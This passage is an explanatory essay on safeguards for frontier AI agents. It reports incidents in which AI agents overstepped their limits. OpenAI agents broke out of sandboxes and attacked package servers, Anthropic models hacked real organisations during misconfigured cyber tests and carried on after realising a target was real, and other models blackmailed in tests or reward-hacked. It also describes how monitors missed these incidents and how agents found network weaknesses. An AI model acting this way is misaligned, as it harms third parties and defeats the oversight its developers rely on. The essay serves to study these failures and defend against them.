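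A restriction can also give an agent a reason to attack it. In May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. The agent had no internet access, so it tried to break into the package server to get them. The same thing happened on a larger scale in July. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and some are probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join the board.

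OpenAI found cases in which an agent in training lacked the tool it needed, searched its surroundings for another way, succeeded, and earned a reward. These rewards strengthened the habit, which became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. A developer who takes away a tool should therefore check that the task can still be done without it, particularly during training.

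### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The models did not have to break out of the test environments, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing company that built them, had left the internet connection open. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

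The models used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

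Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Its fuller assessment is less favourable and adds a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It finds that the models interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. The researchers tested this by restarting Mythos 5 partway through its run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model admitted that it might do real damage but mostly carried on, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Opus 4.7, however, went ahead much less often when the researchers gave it extra clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

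Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This is very likely right, since the models used a connection that was already open. It is less certain that a sealed environment would have stopped a determined attempt to get out, like the one OpenAI's agents made.

Monitoring would have been a less dependable safeguard than limiting access. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Nobody noticed the incidents for months. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the first three had gone undetected for roughly three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven months.

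### Pauses and new limits

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then reviewed the paused work case by case. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Fortune (2026), the company paused parts of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the largest of these restarted on 28 August.

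In September, within weeks of the first failure, a model in training used a configuration error to get out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet, and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused its frontier training again on 20 September and resumed it on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains the new arrangement, in which models in training have no live internet. They can still practise searching, browsing and operating applications in an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web.

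OpenAI then set teams of its strongest models to look for weaknesses in this arrangement. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the company's summary, which says the models found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. They did find ways out of the virtual machines that separate agents from the underlying computers. OpenAI had also kept a few connections for logging, measurement and checking identities, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models found weaknesses in almost every one. The company says it has patched the flaws and tightened the network limits. But METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, so there may well be more.

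These results explain why OpenAI doesn't want to depend on isolation alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, and that it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it.

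Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review turned up the first suspicious transcripts. It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August it had restarted both internal and external cyber evaluations and most of the training, while some high-risk environments were still waiting for a person to review them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the new rules:

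- Cyber evaluations run without internet access unless there is a specific reason for it.
- Before a test begins, the evaluators let the model try to escape under close supervision, and they check that the task has a solution.
- Prompts phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", where earlier ones had only claimed that there was no access.
- A monitor that knows the limits watches the run and ends it if the model crosses them.

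The third rule is a small change, but the old wording had done real harm. A model told that it has no internet access has some reason to treat every website it reaches as part of the simulation. An instruction to stay off the internet doesn't give it that reason, and the sandbox and the monitor remain in place if it disobeys.

### What a halted test costs

Stopping the evaluations was probably right, but it had safety as well as commercial drawbacks. Developers use these tests before release to find out how dangerous a model is and therefore which safeguards it needs. For about a month, outside evaluators, who are best placed to catch what the company has missed, could not run cyber tests on Anthropic's unreleased models. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym altogether and did not automatically let even its lower-risk cyber tests resume.

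Running tests offline also makes them less realistic. The UK institute had turned on the internet so that agents could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. An agent that fails offline might succeed with a program it could have downloaded, so offline results may understate what a criminal could do with the same model. But an agent with open internet access may look up the answers, as Kimi K3 did in August, and its score is then a poor measure of its skill. Evaluators probably need both kinds of test, with online tests reserved for cases where they can stop the agent quickly.

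### Filtered knowledge and open search

Network limits also determine how much a developer gains by filtering a model's training data. In an invented example, a harmful biology plan requires ten specialised facts. An ordinary model can recall eight of them, and a model trained on filtered data can recall none. A search of the open web finds any given fact nine times out of ten. The table shows the average number of facts available to a misaligned agent working alone and to a malicious user with the model's help.

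| | Agent has open search | Agent has no search |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge left in the model | Agent 9.8, user 9.8 | Agent 8, user 9.8 |
| Knowledge filtered out | Agent 9, user 9 | Agent 0, user 9 |

An agent with an ordinary model and open search remembers eight of ten facts and finds nine tenths of the other two, which gives $8 + 2 \times 0.9 = 9.8$. Filtering the training data but leaving search open reduces this only to 9, because the agent looks up what it doesn't know. Cutting off search but leaving the knowledge in the model reduces it to 8, and doing both reduces it to zero. A developer who takes only one of these measures therefore gets very little protection against a misaligned agent.

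The restrictions hardly affect the malicious user in any of the four cells. He can search on his own computer and paste the results into the prompt, and filtered models answer questions about supplied text nearly as well as unfiltered ones. Filtering without search therefore leaves him with most of the knowledge that filtering removed, while the misaligned agent has none of it. If search is open, the agent has it too.

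The example understates the value of the safeguards in one respect, because it assumes that the user searches as skillfully as the agent. A novice may not know which papers to look for, so a filtered model without search could be a real obstacle. But if he runs published weights on his own machine, he can connect whatever tools he likes, and tool restrictions don't limit him.

The zero is optimistic for the agent. A drug company's agent may find the missing papers on the company's own file server, and a capable agent may work out some of the facts itself. An agent may also restore its own access to search. OpenAI's agents started without internet access and got it by hacking, which moves them from the right-hand column of the table to the left. A filter that removes biology knowledge but leaves hacking skill therefore depends on a network limit that the same model may be able to break.

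### What an agent loses without the network

Few customers would accept an agent with no network access. A programming agent needs to install packages and read current documentation, which is why OpenAI's test agents had access to a package server. An agent that books travel or answers email can't do its job offline. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers live internet access unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. The company doesn't claim this for its products, several of which are designed to browse the web and operate applications for users.

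A stored copy of the web recovers some of what a model loses without live network access. It works well for reading but badly for acting, and it goes out of date. It may also help limit capabilities, because a developer could leave dangerous papers out of the copy, and a filtered model could then search widely without finding them. OpenAI doesn't appear to have explored this.

A list of permitted sites is the usual compromise for agents in ordinary use, but choosing the sites takes care. Many useful sites also let visitors upload material, and OpenAI's agents used ordinary public services to store and pass on what they had taken. Letting an agent read such a site but not post to it removes much of that risk, though it also prevents the agent from doing some jobs a customer might want done.

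Developers increasingly leave the network open and check individual actions instead. In OpenAI's Codex, a second model can review any step that needs extra permissions and either block it or ask the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Anthropic's equivalent would have blocked two of the company's first three incidents.

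## Removing writing about AI safety from the training data

Restricting an agent's network access limits what it can look up, but some of the information most useful to a misaligned agent may already be in its weights. Researchers publish a great deal about how developers train AI systems, test them and catch the ones that misbehave. Much of this is on the public web, so a model pretrained on the web learns it.

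*The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset*, a blog post from May 2023, proposed leaving out writing about AI safety and research on machine learning (ML). To pass as well behaved, a deceptive model would need to know that it is an AI model in training, roughly how training changes it, which behaviour its overseers reward, and that they would correct it or switch it off if they saw its real aims. It would also need to tell training from real use and have some idea of how people inspect models. The post argues that a model could not work all this out from scratch, and that without this knowledge it would probably fail to deceive competent overseers on its first attempt, which may be the only one it gets.

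The crudest version of the filter deletes the main online forums for alignment research and every machine-learning paper in the standard preprint archive. The blogger guessed that this would remove about 80 percent of the relevant material, and preferred deleting too much to deleting too little. Losing the forums would do little harm, since they are a tiny share of the trillions of tokens a large model trains on. The papers matter more, and the blogger concedes that a model might reason less well without them. One reader suggested a narrower filter that uses a strong language model to search the data for a few topics, such as how developers test for deception. This now looks like the better design, since the Deep Ignorance filter for biology used less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

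### Two reasons to delete the same text

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tested their filter on medicine but also considered filtering text about AI. They distinguish filtering that limits what a model knows about alignment and evaluation from filtering that changes the model's character. The 2023 proposal relies on the first kind, *ignorance*, in which the model lacks the knowledge it would need to deceive anyone.

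The second mechanism is *disposition*. After pretraining, a developer asks the model to play the part of an AI assistant. If most of the AI systems in its training data lie, scheme and resist being switched off, the model may learn that this is how AI systems behave. TurnTrout (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, warned of this effect and urged AI companies to test for it. (TurnTrout is the pen name of the AI safety researcher Alex Turner.)

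The two mechanisms call for deleting different documents. A technical account of a safety test could help a model recognise the test, even though it contains no villain. A film script about a murderous computer might influence what an agent is inclined to do without helping it deceive anyone.

### How long ignorance would last

O'Brien and three colleagues at Geodesic Research, a British AI safety group, and Redwood Research have tested the ignorance mechanism directly. They pretrained language models with and without text on how an AI system might subvert its developers' safeguards and on the defences against this. The filtered models knew significantly less about subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. Developers can therefore remove the most sensitive material without giving up all machine-learning papers, which the 2023 post warned might be necessary. But the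 experiment, like WMDP, measured what models know, not what an agent could do with tools.

A capable model might also rebuild what the filter removed. A commenter on O'Brien's announcement of the Deep Ignorance results argued that a model would do this with the same reasoning that makes it useful elsewhere, so a developer can't remove this ability and keep the model useful. Marosi and Antal (2026) give some evidence for this in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They withheld the training signal for individual skills in models of chess, the board game Othello, molecular notation and ordinary web text. A chess model never explicitly trained to respond to check still ranked the legal responses almost as well as one that was.

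Marosi and Antal then trained their models on the withheld data. The models learned the missing skill from a small fraction of the data that a new model would have needed, and this fraction shrank as the models improved. The same happened with a programming language withheld from a 7-billion-parameter model. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering only delays a capability, and that learning it later takes less data as models improve.

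Alignment research may be especially easy for a model to reconstruct after filtering. Much of it is reasoning about incentives, such as why a system with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off, and a strong model with a general knowledge of machine learning could redo a lot of that reasoning. It couldn't deduce specific facts, such as which tests a particular company runs and what they look like, so filtering should protect details better than ideas. The 2023 proposal would withhold exact evaluation protocols even from trusted models that help with safety research. The surest way to do that is not to publish them, because an agent with a search tool can read whatever is online, though an agent working inside an AI company may still come across them.

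A more modest use of the filter is to keep published tests informative. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, quoted in the discussion under TurnTrout's post, describes an early version of the model that sometimes repeated fictional details from the company's alignment experiments, such as an invented chicken company that had supposedly been involved in its training. According to Silicon Canals (2026), Anthropic also acknowledges that later Claude models may have been trained on descriptions of a test in which earlier ones resorted to blackmail. If a model behaves well in a test described in its training data, evaluators can't easily tell whether it is only drawing on its memory of the test. Some authors mark documents about such tests with a *canary string*, a unique code that lets developers find and exclude them, but this only works if authors add the code and developers look for it.

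### What happened when a model read about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger public test of the disposition mechanism in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what their training data contained about AI. Each had 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining, as much text as the Deep Ignorance models.

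The first model trained on the ordinary data. For the second, a blocklist removed general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data and 7.9 percent of the midtraining data, and the researchers replaced the removed text by repeating other documents. The last two models kept all the ordinary data and received an extra 1 percent of synthetic text. For one model, this text described AI systems that misbehaved when the stakes were high, and for the other, AI systems that considered misbehaving and chose not to. Language models wrote the synthetic text in formats such as research papers, news reports, lectures and science fiction.

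The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, was always useful for a wide range of goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from published writing on AI safety. Articles and podcasts were the source for 2,671 of them, and the synthetic documents covered those situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect carries over to situations that the added text didn't describe. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

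| Training data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Text about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Text about aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked far better than deleting bad ones and changed much less of the data, since the filter removed about nine times as much text as the researchers added. Filtering still helped, though. O'Brien, who co-wrote this study, had earlier speculated that filtering would affect a model's knowledge but not its attitudes. The 14-point fall suggests that it does affect attitudes to some extent.

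With only two options per scenario, a model that chose at random would score 50. Suppose a model deliberately picks the aligned action in a fraction $k$ of the scenarios and guesses in the rest. Its misalignment score would be

$$m=\frac{1-k}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=1-2m.$$

On the article scenarios, this gives $k=0.10$ for the ordinary model, $0.38$ for the filtered one, $0.82$ for the one trained on text about aligned AI, and about zero for the one trained on text about misaligned AI. The estimate is crude, because real models probably have some aligned preferences and some misaligned ones. But it suggests that the ordinary model mostly had no preference either way, and that even the model trained on billions of tokens about misaligned AI did not clearly prefer misaligned actions. The experiment gives stronger evidence that training on good examples improves a model's behavior than that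 training on bad examples worsens it.

### What survived further training

Companies fine-tune models before selling them, so the effect matters only if it lasts through fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, using 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action in 34 percent of the article scenarios, and the model trained on text about aligned AI did so in 9 percent. The difference persisted after further fine-tuning on harmless tasks.

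After post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AI unexpectedly scored better than the ordinary model, though not as well as the one trained on good examples. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to find and correct in post-training, as other teams found with toxic text. If so, deleting stories about bad AI could sometimes make a finished model worse.

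Adding the good examples late in training also worked. In one variant, the researchers added about 500 million tokens of them, a tenth of the original amount, in the last 1 percent of base training. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model that had seen such text throughout. The method is therefore much more practical than filtering, because a developer can try it on an existing model without retraining from scratch. Adding the examples lowered the average score on seven general tests by two to four points, while filtering lowered it by about one point.

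These results have several limitations. The post-training data mostly concerned misuse, such as dangerous requests, while the scenarios concerned power-seeking and deception, so better-targeted post-training might have closed more of the gap. The synthetic text also resembles the scenarios. The textbook scenarios partly address this concern, but the same language model wrote them in the same format. The models only had to choose between two sentences, which is very different from acting as an agent. The researchers acknowledge that their models are too weak to carry out the kind of scheming they are concerned about. Alignment pretraining also failed to prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave more broadly.

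Anthropic has made a similar claim about its own products. Euronews (2026) quoted the company in May as saying that the blackmail in its tests came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic reported that its models behaved better after training on examples of ethical reasoning, positive portrayals of AI and documents that set out the principles it wants Claude to follow. Its explanation of the blackmail is a company's belief about one behaviour in one test, and Silicon Canals later corrected an article that had treated it as proven. Anthropic has not said that it also removed negative portrayals of AI from the training data.

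### Why deletion could backfire

Removing everything about misaligned AI from the training data also removes the warnings against misaligned behaviour. Training tasks are imperfect, so a model will probably stumble on some way to earn a reward without doing the task (reward hacking), as OpenAI's agents did. A model trained on text about reward hacking can identify what it is doing and has learned that its developers object to it. A model without the concept may instead learn from the reward that people generally want this sort of behaviour. This second model would probably reward-hack less often at first, but correct itself less well afterwards.

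Filtering out writing about AI going wrong also removes most of what a model can learn about which AI behaviour people approve of, and why, because the same articles, arguments and stories cover both. Tice and colleagues think this explains part of their result. Their filtered model had read almost nothing about AI systems in high-stakes situations, while the added documents showed an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it. Combining the filter with the added documents gave about the same result as the documents alone.

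Others have also moved from deleting text to adding it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that making the data safe isn't enough, and proposes inserting regular reflections on safety into the pretraining text. In its follow-up, Geodesic trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents that describe AI systems as misaligned in a special mode, indicated by an invented marker, and aligned otherwise. According to O'Brien, the misalignment then stayed within that mode. This approach would suit a developer who wants a model to understand misalignment without adopting it as part of its ordinary character.

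Deleting training data carelessly can also make a model more misaligned. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses one language model to predict how a fine-tuning dataset will change another model's behaviour, and deletes examples based on the prediction. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's misalignment score by 0.13 without any filter and by 0.09 with this one, a small difference. Fine-tuning on a random half of the data raised the score by 0.21.

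Some researchers doubt that stories matter much. In the discussion of TurnTrout's post, Bronson Schoen examined a model that had expressed a wish to remain in operation. A method for tracing answers back to training data had ranked a script featuring HAL 9000 as the most influential passage and one about a stranded man facing a snake as the second. A model can learn self-preservation from any story about staying alive, and no developer could delete all of those. Another commenter, Raemon, expected the bias from such text to matter for the first AI systems slightly beyond human ability but not for much stronger successors, which would work out the advantages of deception for themselves. TurnTrout replied that the problem is a model learning to expect deception of itself, and that a model can know about deception without doing so.

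Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, worried that people would use the idea to blame those who warn about AI. TurnTrout added a note to the post saying that people should intervene in how AI is trained, and that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions. That seems right, and it is one of the better arguments for filtering and for adding good examples, since either lets people write freely about the danger without worrying about who will train on it.

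### What automated alignment researchers could lose

The main drawback of the 2023 proposal is that AI systems now do alignment research themselves, and removing that research from their training data could make them worse at it. The proposal's answer is to pretrain a model without the research, check the model's aims while it knows too little to fool the checks, and only then fine-tune it on alignment research under close monitoring. In 2023 this was a plan for the future, but by April 2026 Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described how Claude could help with the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

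In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) followed with a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, reward hacking, power-seeking and *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear). For each kind, four agents first wrote a survey of the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would read the survey and the others' results, search the web, choose a method, describe it in a short paper and train the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor.

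A separate program scored the trained model on several public tests, measuring the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved. If a model starts with a score of $b$ on a test where 1 is perfect, and ends with $s$, the share is

$$c=\frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 therefore counts as one half. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls below the ordinary average when progress is uneven. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5 but have a geometric mean of 0.3. The program also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Another copy of Claude read the code first and blocked methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

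Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap on all ten failures. Their leading methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

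The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise their ideas and the people could not. The agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner see it as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. They point out that every failure in the study already had a public test, that the tests are only stand-ins for real misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

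In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had used a training set of about 2,400 examples to close 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The researchers measured only ten failures, but the task is close to what people hope AI systems will do, which is align their own successors.

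The agents relied heavily on published work. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on a single known technique, and on power-seeking, 95 percent used a standard way of training on preferences. In one sycophancy run without the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7 percent of the gap, compared with 29.4 percent with it. Cutting off the internet made no detectable difference. Each figure comes from a single run, and none of these tests changed what Claude had learned in pretraining, so they measure the value of reading the literature during the task, not how much a model would lose if that literature were filtered from its training data.

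A filtered model could read a survey too, and the filtered biology models did almost as well as the unfiltered one when the answer was in the prompt. The loss might therefore be modest for routine work on known failures. It would probably be larger where there is no test yet and a researcher has to imagine how a more capable system could go wrong. Chen, Wen and Kirchner list unknown and rare failures among the main obstacles to automating this work, and the filter removes the writing that helps a model imagine them. Putting that writing in the prompt would also give it to a misaligned model doing the research, so the filter protects the developer only until the model starts the job.

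Filtering would weaken oversight in the same way. Claude also served as the monitor in this study, reading the agents' work for signs of cheating. It flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, and in most of those cases the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. A monitor that had never read about cheating by AI systems would have more trouble recognising subtler cases. People who ask a chatbot about the risks of AI, including officials who have to regulate it, would also get worse answers. A developer can avoid some of these losses by keeping an unfiltered version for research and monitoring, but that model would have the knowledge the developer wanted to keep from its agents.

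### A filter aimed at one threat

Filtering alignment research out of the training data is aimed almost entirely at misaligned agents, whereas filtering out biology can, at least in principle, also limit malicious users. A poisoner or hacker gains nothing from a model's knowledge of how developers test for deception, and a model pretrained without that knowledge can explain toxins or write exploits just as well. Changing the model's disposition doesn't do much to prevent misuse either, because a model that would never resist being switched off may still help a persuasive criminal.

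The exception is a user who wants help building AI systems or tampering with them. If the filter removes machine-learning research, as the crude version does, the model is less useful to someone training a dangerous model or stripping the safeguards from an open one. But it is also less useful to legitimate machine-learning engineers, and the malicious user can read the same papers or paste them into the prompt. The narrower filter that O'Brien and his colleagues tested keeps general machine-learning knowledge, so it loses most of this benefit.

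Adding text also carries a risk, since a hostile developer could use the same method to add examples of AI behaving badly. Tice and colleagues consider this risk minor because the bad examples raised the misalignment score by only six points, and anyone who trains a model has simpler ways to make it harmful.

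## Keeping a more capable version for researchers and overseers

A program that screens for weapons or hacking content has to recognise that content, and an evaluator who wants to know the worst a model could do has to test a version without safeguards. Both need the abilities that capability limitation removes, so a developer that limits the model it sells usually has to keep a more capable one for itself.

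Keeping a more capable version is easy when the only safeguard is refusal. Anthropic keeps *helpful-only* versions of its models, which it trains to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. It uses them to test for dangerous capabilities, because a model that refuses a question about pathogens can look as harmless as one that doesn't know the answer. These versions take fairly little extra training, since they share their pretraining with the model on sale and differ only in the later stages.

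Filtering pretraining data makes it much harder to keep a more capable version. If a company removed virology from the data, even the helpful-only version would answer questions about viruses without refusing, but its answers would be wrong, so it would be a poor monitor for an agent working in a laboratory. Evaluators also need a matching model trained on unfiltered data to measure how much the filter achieved, and that kind of comparison is missing for Opus 5.

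Filters that remove dangerous text from training data depend on models that know the subject. Deep Ignorance used Llama 3.3 70B to select search terms for its filter, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate at identifying weapons text in Anthropic's experiment. If every developer filtered all their models thoroughly, they would struggle to build new filters.

Scientists outside the company also lose some useful abilities when a model's training data is filtered. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, the largest filtered model was clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in only one family of viruses, the retroviruses, which include HIV. A trusted laboratory could restore that ability as cheaply as an attacker could, so there is little need to keep a second, more capable version of a small open model. Retraining a large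 language model costs more, and *Beyond Data Filtering* cites evidence that models learn a subject less well when it is introduced only after pretraining.

A developer could train one model on all the data and another on the filtered data, but this would mean repeating pretraining, the most expensive step. A developer who wanted to give virologists, security engineers and nuclear physicists different versions would have to repeat it for each group.

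### How gradient routing works

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get both versions from a single training run. The developer sets aside a small share of the model's parameters for the *forget domain*, the subject the public version should not know.

After each prediction in ordinary training, the training program calculates the *gradient*, a list of the changes to each weight that would have improved the prediction, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. Gradient routing multiplies the list by a mask that depends on the subject of the passage. In its simplest form, the update is

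$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i(x)\, g_i(x).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is one weight, $g_i(x)$ is its entry in the gradient for passage $x$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The mask $m_i(x)$ is 1 if the passage may change the weight and 0 otherwise. For a passage about virology, the mask is 1 for the reserved parameters and 0 for all the others, so whatever the model learns from the passage goes into the reserved parameters. After training, the developer sets these parameters to zero in one copy, which should remove its knowledge of virology, and leaves them unchanged in another, which should keep it.

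Routing has an advantage over simply deleting the labelled virology passages when the labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues trained a model of 303 million parameters on educational web pages and routed the updates for a single word, "California", to one number in the model's activations. Afterwards that number was also closely associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although nobody had routed those words. They call this *absorption*. Once the reserved part has specialised in a subject, the model mostly uses it to process similar text, so unlabelled passages on the subject mostly change that part as well.

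One test of gradient routing used a small model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees or forests. When only some of those stories were labelled, routing the training updates from labelled stories to reserved neurons and then deleting those neurons removed the subject better than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data.

### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering*, a December 2025 paper from a research fellowship that Anthropic runs, improves on this method with *Selective Gradient Masking* (SGTM). The original version blocks the correction signal, or gradient, partway through the network, which disturbs the training of everything behind the block. SGTM computes the whole gradient normally and then discards the unwanted entries.

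It also divides the training text into three groups. Text that a classifier confidently assigns to the forget domain updates only the reserved parameters. Text that is confidently harmless passes through the model with the reserved parameters set to zero, which trains the rest of the model to work without them. All other text, including any that the classifier missed, trains the whole model as usual.

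The researchers first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, because they could then mislabel exactly as much text as they liked. In one run, they left 20 percent of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The share that leaked into the public version was therefore

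$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.007.$$

With filtering, this share is 1 by definition, because the model learns from every token that the filter misses. SGTM's leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. With perfect labels, filtering removed the language as well as SGTM and harmed the model's English less. The case for SGTM therefore depends on some labels being wrong, which is always true of web-scale data.

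A more realistic test used 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and the site's own topic labels, with biology as the forget domain. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter, which deleted biology articles, and a strict filter, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much training computation each 254-million-parameter model in effect lost. A 38 percent loss means the model predicts the test text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 38 percent less computation.

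| Method | General knowledge | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 10% gain | 7% loss | 95% loss |
| Strict filter | 15% gain | 67% loss | 96% loss |
| SGTM, after deletion | 5% loss | 38% loss | 99% loss |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because they spent the freed training time on other articles. SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than the strict filter and kept much more knowledge of neighbouring subjects, but did modestly worse on everything else.

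SGTM also held up well against retraining. The researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. This took 50 steps after RMU, 325 after the weak filter, and 350 after either the strict filter or SGTM. The 350 steps used about 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two thirds of all the biology in the original training data. That is not a lot in absolute terms, because the model is tiny by current standards. The researchers expect SGTM to do no better than filtering against a user who pastes in the missing documents.

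A developer using SGTM has to trade the capable copy's knowledge of biology against how thoroughly biology is removed from the public copy. With the settings that gave these results, the copy that kept its reserved parameters was bad at biology, with an 85 percent loss of effective computation. One attention head and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer weren't enough to learn the subject in isolation. When the researchers enlarged the reserved part and let biology text change some of the shared parameters, the capable copy's loss fell to 30 percent. But more biology then survived in the public copy, whose loss was 88 percent, compared with about 95 percent for filtering.

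### Several subjects in one training run

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, seem to have eased this trade-off with a related method called GRAM, which adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the model. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module, and in their main experiment it also updated the shared parameters about half the time. On general text, they sometimes switched on a random module so that the shared parameters would learn to work with or without the modules.

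The main GRAM model had 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module was about 6 percent of the model's size. Since the developer can switch each module on or off, a single training run gives $2^4 = 16$ versions. GRAM came close to separately filtered models on the subjects it kept and on those it removed, and it needed one training run instead of the five needed for five filtered models. Its results stayed similar to filtering's in models of up to 5 billion parameters, apart from one odd result at the largest size.

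A simpler method did as well as GRAM when all the labels were right. It trains the shared model on filtered data and then adds a small set of extra weights, known as a *LoRA adapter*, for each subject. However, the adapters interfered with one another when several were active, and the method lost more of its effectiveness than GRAM did when half the labels were missing. In that test, the adapter model and the filtered model both predicted the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through its training, compared with 60 percent for GRAM. Even a perfect filter leaves much of this ability, because much of predicting a virology paper is predicting English.

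GRAM's resistance to tampering is less well established. Roland and colleagues gave their attacker about half a million tokens of retraining data, compared with 305 million in the Deep Ignorance tests, and they expect a larger attack to recover some of the removed capability. They measured how well the models predict text but didn't test what the models can do. They also don't know whether the separation survives the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, which every commercial model goes through.

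Some evidence suggests that routing can damage a model. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used a similar method to confine memorised text, and the resulting model performed worse than a standard one even before the reserved neurons were deleted. The method's way of masking gradients may be part of the reason, since the SGTM researchers found that the original version of routing wasted most of its training computation on their Wikipedia task. Memorised passages on many subjects may also be harder to confine than a single subject.

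### Modules for verified users

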